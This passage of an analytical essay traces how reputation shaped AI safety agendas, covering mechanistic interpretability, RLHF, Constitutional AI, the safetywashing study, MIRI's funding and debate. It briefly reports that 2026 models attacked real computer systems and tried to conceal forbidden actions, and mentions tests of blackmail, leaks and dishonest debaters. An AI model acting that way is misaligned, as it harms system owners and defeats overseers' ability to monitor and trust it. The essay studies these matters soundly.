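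Hendrycks and Hiscott replied in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and argued that the attention it received should depend on its track record, not mainly on the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. They also argued that a large model's parameters fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would have to leave out most of the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

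The critics' list of failures is partly unfair to the agenda. It includes saliency maps, which Olah's group was trying to replace, and counting them helps the critics describe more than a decade of failure. Their more recent examples are stronger. Researchers at DeepMind took months to find a group of components involved in one task in a large model, and those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

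The essay contains no grant or staffing figures to support its claim about Anthropic's influence. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer some support by observing that Anthropic's work often becomes a focus for the whole community. DeepMind's decisions count against the claim, because the team reduced its work on autoencoders shortly before Amodei asked for more investment in interpretability, and moved even further from his ambitious version of the agenda afterwards. An organisation with its own experts and data could evidently resist a famous advocate, though students and small funders may find that harder.

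Hendrycks also had a competing agenda to promote, representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons and uses them to change a model's behaviour. The essay recommends it as a better approach and cites his group's own results. The success with Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly supports this preference, because it used a pattern of this kind. But the idea of steering a model by adding such patterns was already in a 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues. Both sides have therefore had earlier work like theirs overlooked, and both have an interest in which agenda grows.

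### The agenda in late 2026

Despite these doubts, the field kept growing. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says it went from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, amid "enormous hype". Nanda thought the most ambitious version of the agenda was probably dead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, several non-profits and universities such as MIT and Harvard, which shows that the agenda had spread well beyond the company that popularised it.

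Mechanistic interpretability had a less secure standing at academic conferences. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a workshop on the subject in 2024, but Amodei had heard that ICML later rejected a very popular one on grounds that seemed like a pretext. He saw this as a sign of cultural resistance among academics. Conferences reject many workshops for ordinary reasons, so the story is weak evidence that the label did harm. ICML hosted another mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2026.

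Anthropic's 2026 research covered emotion concepts in language models, training Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, and a mental workspace whose contents may not appear in the model's answers. Researchers studied the workspace with the Jacobian lens, a tool that reads out concepts partway through the model's processing. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe and release code for an improved version, which incorporates a change first proposed in a LessWrong post. Outsiders could therefore build on Anthropic's method and have their improvement adopted within months.

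In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts. Over the previous year it had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch fewer failures. The company also needed to explain why its models had attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Like DeepMind, Anthropic had moved away from complete reverse engineering, but it expected to need interpretability more than before.

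OpenAI's interest followed similar trouble. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability startup backed by Anthropic, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would independently evaluate its models and safeguards. Considering buying one of its evaluators creates an obvious conflict of interest for OpenAI, but the company presumably values Goodfire's skills.

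Individual reputation may have mattered too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was especially interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Cammarata had studied neurons at OpenAI before moving to Goodfire. In October 2026 he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay which argues that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He wrote that the famous neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, and that the last layer of its network had looked tangled because of ordinary design problems. With later design improvements, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

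*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that one researcher called the post the most important AI paper of the year, while Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

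Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis. If he is right, much of the work on autoencoders was meant to separate representations that were less mixed together than they appeared, and a few researchers' early reading of one small image model influenced years of research by others. That would resemble an information cascade. However, mathematics and later work on language models also supported superposition, so the field was not relying on those early examples alone.

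### Reputation, cheap experiments and real results

Part of the agenda's appeal was clearly that experiments required few resources. Amodei advertised that much of the work doesn't need huge computing resources, and free autoencoders, guides and code made it easier still. A student could finish a project on a small model in a few months and add to a shared set of tools, as in Fujimura's account of the bandwagon in cancer research.

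The older community's experiments were also cheap. A student could train a probe on a downloadable language model years before most people had heard of mechanistic interpretability, so low costs alone can't explain why so many newcomers joined the younger community. That community also offered an argument that the work could help prevent a catastrophe, training programmes such as MATS, and the prospect of a job at Anthropic. Its famous founders helped provide all of these, which fits Frickel and Gross's theory of intellectual movements better than it fits a simple preference for famous names.

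Timing seriously weakens the comparison. The newer community turned to language models just as they were becoming powerful and famous, and public interest would have brought more students to the subject whatever it was called. The older community was growing before then, and it might have grown much faster even without Anthropic's help.

Real results explain the field's growth better in some periods than in others. Much of the growth came before the methods had proved useful for safety, as Amodei's own remarks in 2025 imply. Scientific discoveries such as the cooperating attention heads still gave people a good reason to join, and rivals with no motive to flatter Anthropic found them exciting. By late 2026, practical need had become more important. Anthropic had used interpretability to repair a broken safety test, and Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to know why their models had broken into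 computer systems. A company in that position has reasons to hire interpretability researchers even if it doesn't care about their prestige.

Reputation best explains which topics and terms researchers chose. Established researchers adopted a new name for work that often resembled what they were already doing, and dozens of people took up autoencoders soon after Anthropic's results. About a year and a half later, DeepMind found that autoencoders compared poorly with linear probes, a standard tool that language researchers had used since 2016. Admiration for Anthropic may have delayed this comparison, but researchers also needed time to train good autoencoders on capable models. Once the tests were done, a leading team acted on the results quickly.

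A funder could test the label's effect fairly easily by giving two groups of reviewers the same proposal, entitled "mechanistic interpretability" for one group and "analysis of language models" for the other. Both titles would accurately describe a study that traces causes inside a model. The funder should include reviewers from both communities, because a name that attracts alignment donors may put off some academics.

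## Case history: reinforcement learning from human feedback

Mechanistic interpretability won much of its support before anyone had shown that it improved a product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also had well-known supporters, but it soon gave companies something they could sell. If reputation drove RLHF's spread, companies should have adopted it when famous people and laboratories endorsed it. If commercial usefulness drove its spread, they should have waited until it made money, then adopted it regardless of who had invented it.

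### How the method works

Developers usually start with a language model that has learned to answer requests by imitating written examples. People compare several of its answers to the same request.

The developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score, r. For two answers, A and B, the scores imply a probability that a person will prefer A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

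This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Its prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%, and with a 3-point gap it is about 95%. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in a similar way, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. For each comparison, training adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's actual choice, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes.

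Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores. They usually maximise

(average score) − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance measures how much the model's probabilities for different answers have changed. The second term is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. If training pursues the scores too far, the model can end up with answers that score well but are bad, a problem known as over-optimisation. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started, as Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

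### Precedents and credit

People had trained software with praise and criticism long before ChatGPT. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an early example, Cobot, an agent in a text-based virtual world that learned from its users' rewards and punishments. One difficulty, noted in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), was that people gave less feedback over time.

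TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, was closer to the modern method. A trainer scored the agent's actions, and the agent learned to predict the scores. It then chose the action with the highest predicted score, without considering later consequences, according to *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019).

Christiano and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced scores with comparisons. People watched pairs of video clips, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better clip in each pair. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in code.

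Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that they collected comparisons much as Wilson and colleagues had in 2012. They claimed scale as their contribution. Akrour's group had studied small problems and movements with four degrees of freedom, while the new method handled movements with dozens, as well as Atari games.

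Later accounts gave the predecessors less credit. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) traced RLHF to the 2017 paper and a 2018 sequel. Its related-work section covers many uses of human feedback in language, but not TAMER, Akrour or Wilson. Lambert starts the history with TAMER but calls the 2017 paper the primary reference.

Credit moved to researchers at two famous laboratories, which looks like the Matthew effect. But the 2017 paper showed that the method worked on much harder problems, which is a good reason to cite it. Familiarity may also have played a part, because Christiano and Leike co-wrote both the 2017 and 2022 papers.

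### Why companies adopted it

Famous backing did not make RLHF useful for language straight away. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post written soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano recalled that a 2017 prototype with language models had not looked promising enough to expand. In 2019, a team that Geoffrey Irving had started at OpenAI finished the company's first language project with RLHF. The method had much the same supporters at the same company throughout, so the improvement in language models explains the change better than reputation does.

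The commercial case became clear in 2022 with InstructGPT, a set of models that Ouyang and colleagues made by training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and compare the models' outputs. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

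A model less than a hundredth of the size is much cheaper to run, so a company could use the method to cut its costs, improve its answers, or both. Training the largest InstructGPT model with RLHF took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, further work of this kind was a better investment than a larger model. A rival with its own model and customers could repeat the comparison regardless of who had invented the method.

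The judges were mostly the same contractors whose preferences had shaped the models, but contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences. A more serious limitation is that the original GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, so the judges' preference for the other models shows the combined value of imitating good answers and learning from comparisons, not the value of RLHF alone.

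People also disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. OpenAI announced that it had trained the chatbot with RLHF, "using the same methods as InstructGPT", and an estimate quoted in the discussion of Christiano's post put its users at 100 million within two months. One critic in that discussion attributed most of this success to RLHF. Christiano thought that training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that people were mainly responding to an easy chat interface and to progress they had not noticed.

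Comparing two earlier OpenAI models provides a partial test of how much RLHF helps. The company trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, but other commenters pointed out that their training data might also have differed. The critic later cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF, but was relying on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Neither comparison establishes how much RLHF contributes, so some of its reputation may come from a popular product that succeeded for other reasons.

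That reputation did not persuade everyone. Lambert recalls that after ChatGPT many companies doubted that they needed RLHF, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" became a common phrase. Many groups that released their models openly also could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. A simpler method, direct preference optimization (DPO), appeared in May 2023. It learns from the same kind of comparisons but needs no separate reward model. It spread only in the autumn, after developers found a training setting that worked and released strong models. Lambert helped build some of those models, so he has an interest in this account, but he also saw the change at first hand.

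The earliest adopters are weak evidence for either explanation. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all employed researchers who co-wrote the 2017 paper, knew the method well and did not need to rely on its reputation. Meta and NVIDIA employed none of them and adopted the method later, for Llama 2 and Nemotron. They could have been copying a famous competitor, but by then they also had good evidence that users liked the results.

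### Constitutional AI

Anthropic gave its variation on RLHF a more memorable name, *Constitutional AI*. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used about ten written principles, and no human labels for harmful answers, to train a model to be harmless. The model first answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies. It then criticised each answer using one of the principles and rewrote it, and the researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers.

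The second stage was ordinary RLHF, except that an AI system guided by the principles, rather than a person, chose the less harmful of two answers. The reward model learned from those choices, while people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The new parts were the AI judgements of harmlessness and the cycle of criticism and revision.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to earlier ones that had learned from human judgements of harm. Part of the improvement may come from a change in the instructions. Crowdworkers had previously rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while the new evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

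Bai and colleagues chose the name "Constitutional AI" because a short list of principles was enough to train the model, and to emphasise that developers always choose some principles, even if they keep them hidden. But "constitution" also suggests public authority and consent. They had picked these principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommended that a wider group revise them. Someone who knew only the name could easily imagine a more democratic process, though only a survey could show how many people did.

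The name has since encouraged some people to take the legal comparison seriously. *Living constitutions* (2026) draws on constitutional theory to design principles for sovereign AI models, and presents a written constitution as valuable because people can read, cite and argue with it. Outsiders have also used Anthropic's document in technical work. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) turns Claude's current constitution into 329 scoring criteria for behaviour such as overstating certainty. It uses that document because few companies have published such broad specifications, although OpenAI also has.

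Other companies have adopted the method more readily than the name. OpenAI calls its approach for reasoning models "deliberative alignment", and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says it appears to use the same kind of feedback. Lambert's textbook treats feedback from AI as a general tool, with Constitutional AI as one example. Companies have enough commercial reason to use the method because it saves on human labels and lets them change a model's goals without collecting new labels, and they can get both benefits without using Anthropic's terms.

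### The Safetywashing study

If a more capable model also gives answers that people prefer, a company can describe gains in capability as progress on alignment. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) called this "safetywashing" and tested how easily it could happen.

They first measured general capability in 26 chat models. They combined the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation in the results as possible, about 71%. They then ranked the models by this score and by their results on safety benchmarks, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on safety benchmarks.

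| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering very hard science questions, as used in scalable oversight research | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against another model | 62.1% |
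| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests' average correlation with one another was 67.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that the two measures of human preference, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, mostly track capability, and that a laboratory could improve its "alignment" results without making its models safer. They recommended that anyone who proposes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

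The study is good evidence that the label could earn undeserved credit, but much weaker evidence that it has. In its main example, Google DeepMind used part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had intended that part to check question answering. The study did not examine whether such results misled funders or customers. Dan Hendrycks, the critic of mechanistic interpretability, was a senior author and again had an interest in which research counted as safety.

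A high correlation with capability across models also doesn't show that a safety method does nothing. Suppose RLHF made every model equally less likely to give harmful advice. The ranking of the models would stay the same, and so would its correlation with capability. To measure the method's effect, researchers would have to compare each model with and without it. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that the Brier score, which measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is misleading for comparing different models but can still be useful for comparing techniques on one model.

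Some later writers have questioned whether safety and capability should be measured on the same kind of scale. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 could reasonably be rated less safe than the much weaker GPT-2, because only GPT-5 can help design weapons. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found preliminary signs in several that more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more.

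Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Safety, or Just Capability?* Scores on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 (60% in the earlier study's notation) with success at customer-service tasks, at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at only 0.08 with resisting attempts to bypass safeguards. When the researchers roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither relationship is well established.

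The correlation also depended on which score was used. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents, the headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with one of the knowledge tests, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score. The results from Wang and colleagues therefore support the warning about labels, but not a general rule that safety scores just measure capability.

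### Does RLHF count as alignment progress?

InstructGPT was clearly progress under the common definition of alignment as matching people's intentions. It followed instructions more reliably than GPT-3 and, on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, made up information roughly half as often. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they were not directly addressing problems that would arise only with superhuman systems. They had also aligned the model with a particular group, mainly their contractors and the researchers who instructed them.

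Christiano later defended RLHF research by arguing that researchers need to implement simple solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious proposals, including debate, also require a way to learn from expensive human judgements. He did not think every improvement to RLHF was an improvement in alignment, and wanted researchers to justify each project by the important failures it might prevent.

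Critics replied that RLHF made AI more profitable and so sped up the arrival of dangerous systems. Christiano guessed that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while his main critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Others worried that the method hides bad behaviour without removing its cause. Christiano answered that researchers could still study models without RLHF, and that the method made realistic failures easier to produce.

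One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work made no difference, and if they would not have, the researchers sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something earlier matters even when it is inevitable, though he expected that companies would have adopted RLHF, or something that worked equally well, once it mattered commercially. If he is right, he deserves less blame and less credit, and the inventors' reputation affected the timing of RLHF more than its eventual adoption.

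### The method in 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert describes it as the dominant way to teach models style and other preferences that are hard to specify. Much of the innovation has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answer to a problem, such as one in mathematics. Lambert's group coined that term in 2024, but he credits the Chinese company DeepSeek with popularising the method through its R1 model. DeepSeek documented its training unusually clearly, and Alibaba and Xiaomi used similar methods.

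Verifiable rewards avoid some weaknesses of human ratings, but only where a program can check the answer. Developers would still need scalable oversight for answers that neither people nor programs can check.

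## Case history: agent foundations, debate and the funding of alignment theory

RLHF spread once companies could sell what it produced, but alignment theory rarely gives them anything to sell, so it depends on donors who will pay for mathematics that may take years to become useful. In 2016 the largest of these donors, Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving), considered giving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a theory group, about $1.5 million a year and settled on $500,000. In 2026 it promised up to $160 million to Resolution, another theory group, which had launched only weeks before.

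MIRI worked outside universities and had an awkward reputation among academics. Resolution's founders included a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher who was chief scientist of a government institute. Reputation is one obvious explanation for the difference in their funding. Other possible explanations are that the two groups proposed different work and that the funder had become much richer in the ten years between the proposals.

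### Logical induction

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and spent years publicising the risks of advanced AI. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research on agent foundations. Its best-known result is logical induction. In 2016 MIRI said this method gives reasonable probabilities to mathematical conjectures and "outpaces deduction".

Textbook probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Anyone who knows the definition of π would therefore know whether its trillion-trillionth digit is a 7. A real reasoner can't calculate that far and should presumably say the chance is 10%. Logical induction gives a precise account of why 10% is a good answer and 5% is a bad one.

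Logical induction works like a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if someone proves the statement, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. While proofs slowly arrive, simple computer programs trade the shares to profit from prices that are too high or too low. The method sets prices so that no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

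Suppose the market charges 5 cents for a share in "this digit is a 7" for each of a long run of digits of π. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a program that buys every share pays 5 cents for something worth 10 cents on average, and after a million purchases it is about $50,000 ahead. The rule against unlimited profits means this can't continue, so the price must move towards 10 cents, unless some quick program can predict the digits better. Similarly, if a quick program can recognise a family of true theorems, their prices approach $1 before the proofs are found.

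These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known algorithm is far too slow for practical use. MIRI hoped that understanding ideal reasoning would help people design AI systems whose reasoning they could trust. Sceptics doubted that such an idealised description would reveal much about neural networks, which nobody designs step by step.

### The referees' doubts

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it asked MIRI for five of its best recent results. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, divided up the four results that were available as papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also reviewed papers. Daniel Dewey, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction,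 and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after a presentation.

Most reviewers considered the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. One exception was a paper on computer-checked proofs, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The staff compared the overall output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

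The advisers also doubted that the agenda, even if it succeeded, would reduce the risks of AI. They strongly agreed that it was especially unlikely to help if deep learning (the training of large neural networks) led to transformative AI within 20 years.

The advisers had their own research interests. Christiano would soon publish the main RLHF paper with Amodei, and Olah went on to found mechanistic interpretability, so some of the people judging MIRI's agenda later pioneered rival approaches. In such a small field, almost anyone qualified to judge would have had a similar interest. But Christiano was the most favourable of the four. Because he had thought about the subject longest, Open Philanthropy suspected that he might see value the others had missed.

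MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made substantial progress, reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had time for much longer discussions. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against the work. But a funder that accepted this argument from every applicant could never turn anyone down on technical grounds.

### A grant chosen as a signal

A grant of $1.5 million a year would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy thought it could defend any amount from nothing to that figure, and chose $500,000 because this would "most accurately signal our attitude toward MIRI". That was roughly what it expected to offer strong academic applicants, though not the very strongest. By choosing the amount for what it would signal to others, Open Philanthropy was using its reputation as well as its money.

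On the page, the funder also complains that MIRI had hurt the reputation of the whole subject. MIRI's staff sometimes communicated undiplomatically, and the funder believed this had made mainstream AI researchers dismissive of alignment, or afraid to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. If that is true, it is a legitimate reason to give less money, but the funder doesn't say how many researchers had stayed away.

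MIRI had written in detail about the problem of giving AI systems the right values as early as 2001, and the advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some money in recognition of that work. They also valued having people in the field who thought differently. Part of the grant compensated MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest so far, and it covered about a quarter of the institute's annual budget.

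### One favourable review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. It had planned to wait longer before reconsidering its support. It moved sooner mainly because a machine-learning researcher had reviewed the logical induction results and praised them highly. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but said they were interested in AI safety and were considered outstanding by at least one of its close advisers and by the machine-learning community generally.

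Two of the three qualifications concern reputation. MIRI's own standing had not obviously improved, but someone with high standing had vouched for its work, and that was enough to change the decision. The technical advisers remained sceptical on balance. Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant on the strength of one review, but that this review mattered because it already valued MIRI's thoughtfulness, distinctive views and shared values.

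A single enthusiastic review is weaker evidence when a funder has consulted many people. If each expert has a 10% chance of loving a mediocre research programme, the chance that at least one of ten independent experts will love it is about 65%. But Open Philanthropy concluded only that MIRI's work had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, and one excellent researcher's enthusiasm is reasonable support for that claim.

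The work had changed too. The outside referees in 2016 had seen only earlier results, but by 2017 a paper on logical induction was public. The second grant may therefore reflect better research, a more prestigious referee, or both. A funder could test the effect of a referee's prestige by giving its staff the same favourable review under a famous name and under an unknown one, and comparing the grants they recommended.

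Another reason for MIRI's increase had nothing to do with MIRI or its referee. By 2017 the funder had made several more grants in AI safety and was less worried that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) gave the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms $2.4 million over four years for safety research by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. It described Bengio's group as one of the world's preeminent deep learning laboratories but mentioned no comparable record in safety, so the group's reputation clearly counted. The grant came to $600,000 a year, less than half of what MIRI received three months later. Academic prestige did not guarantee more money, although university groups have other income and the two requests may have differed.

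### Secrecy, stalled research and advocacy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private by default, partly because it feared some might speed up the development of dangerous AI. Outsiders then had very little new work to judge, so anyone who wanted to support it had to rely on MIRI's earlier record, the opinions of insiders, or trust in the people involved.

In 2019, a committee that made grants to groups connected with effective altruism gave MIRI another $2.65 million. Open Philanthropy set the amount by combining the committee members' judgments, and its view of the main arguments for and against MIRI had changed little. A further $7.7 million followed in 2020, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Open Philanthropy's general support for MIRI from 2016 to 2020 totaled about $14.6 million, most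 of it committed after MIRI turned to private research. Committee members may have learned about that research privately, but the public could not check whether the larger grants followed better results.

At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the research directions it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Its leaders, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in them to make them the main focus. A lack of money is a poor explanation, because the largest grant had arrived that year. Soares and Yudkowsky were the programme's strongest advocates and had reason to protect its reputation, which makes their admission more credible than criticism from a rival.

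MIRI later concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. In January 2024 it made public communication and policy its priorities, to try to stop the race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The new priorities were in a sense a return to the work that had made MIRI's name, because it had always been better known for its warnings than for its theorems.

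### How debate works

Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, connects more directly to existing AI systems than agent foundations does. Training rewards the system the judge picks as the winner.

Suppose an AI claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $1 million, and a judge has time to read only one invoice. A second AI disputes the claim. The first AI must then give a total for each half of the pile, and the judge checks that the two totals add up to $1 million. If the overall total is wrong, the total for at least one half must be wrong, and the second AI picks a half with a wrong total. They repeat the process with that half. After ten rounds the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge can read.

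Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They used computational complexity theory to show how much adding an opposing AI can help the judge. A judge who hears from only one AI can confirm answers to problems in the class NP, whose correct answers come with evidence that is quick to check. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that is probably much larger. It contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

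"AI safety via debate" (2018) includes a small experiment in which a program had to identify a handwritten digit after seeing only six pixels. With random pixels, the program was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a dishonest one chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

Real arguments are harder to divide than the invoices in the example, where the second AI knows which half is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could build an argument with so many steps that the honest debater would know it contained a mistake but be unable to find it. Human judges also have prejudices and can be persuaded by a clever falsehood. Much of the later theoretical work has been on finding rules that would still reward honesty under these conditions.

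### Irving's career and the spread of debate

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, then to the UK AI Security Institute, where he became chief scientist, and in 2026 to Resolution. Debate research moved with him to DeepMind and the institute. In 2023, while at DeepMind, he published a version of debate with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras in which an honest debater needs much less computing power. In 2025, when Irving was at the institute, the three proposed a partial answer to the problem of untraceable mistakes. The institute's alignment team ran the Alignment Project, the government-backed fund for outside research, and listed debate among the subjects it wanted to develop.

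This record suggests that Irving personally brought the agenda into new organisations. An employer may have hired him because it already wanted this kind of research, in which case his arrival was both a result and a cause of its interest.

Other researchers continued to work on debate without Irving. A group at New York University tested short debates on difficult reading questions in 2022 and found that they did not help people answer more accurately. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported better results in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a story that the judges could not see. Human judges answered 88% of questions about it correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. DeepMind researchers also published a large study of debate in 2024, after Irving had left, and found that the gains depended heavily on the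 task.

Research on debate continued at DeepMind after the method's co-inventor left, and other groups tested it. This suggests that the idea attracted support on its merits. If it had depended only on his standing, DeepMind would probably have lost interest and other groups would have had little reason to test it. His involvement seems to matter more for institutional commitment. It is much harder for a government institute to build a team around the theory than for an outside group to run an experiment on debate, and the institute built its team with him as chief scientist.

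An analyst could test this by counting the staff and papers devoted to debate at each organisation before, during and after Irving's time there. Organisations that tried to recruit him and failed would be a useful comparison, if the analyst could identify them.

### Timaeus and Resolution

Resolution brought Irving and others from the institute's alignment team together with Timaeus, the singular learning theory group. Timaeus's head of research, Daniel Murfet, had given up a tenured position in pure mathematics to work on this.

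A central quantity in singular learning theory measures how much room a network has to change its settings without performing noticeably worse. Take two networks with a single setting, w. In the first the error is w², so it stays below 0.0001 only when w is within 0.01 of zero. In the second the error is w⁴, and w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero. The second network has ten times as many good settings. More generally, as the permitted error ε shrinks, the volume of good settings shrinks roughly in proportion to

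ε^λ,

where λ, the learning coefficient, is 1/2 for the first network and 1/4 for the second. (Large networks can need an extra logarithmic factor.) In an idealised form of learning, solutions with a smaller λ have an advantage over others that fit the data equally well. This is the quantity that researchers at Timaeus track during training.

The founders of Resolution see the two agendas as complementary. Learning theory might show when to intervene in training, and debate might show which behaviour to reward. They want principled reasons to expect a system that behaves well in tests to behave well elsewhere. One goal is to prove that a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour rare, given enough time and data. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, so they plan to prove it under simplifying assumptions and then bring practice as close to those assumptions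 as possible.

They launched the organisation as Sequent in June 2026. Two weeks later Irving announced a new name, because a friend's recently launched company was already called Sequent. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million.

The launch post gives two reasons for expecting to attract leading theorists: "scientific reputation" and the absence of any large organisation for alignment theory. As evidence of reputation, it cites Irving's early role in RLHF, his work on debate and the language-model teams he led at DeepMind, along with Murfet's move from pure mathematics. The post is unusually open about treating reputation as an asset. This is also a sensible argument about hiring, since a mathematician thinking of leaving a secure job may want to know who else will be there.

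RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is another new organisation that seeks formal guarantees for AI. It makes a similar appeal, emphasising its founders' record of turning vague concepts into precise definitions in cryptography and other fields. New institutes have little other evidence to offer because they have no results of their own yet.

### Six weeks

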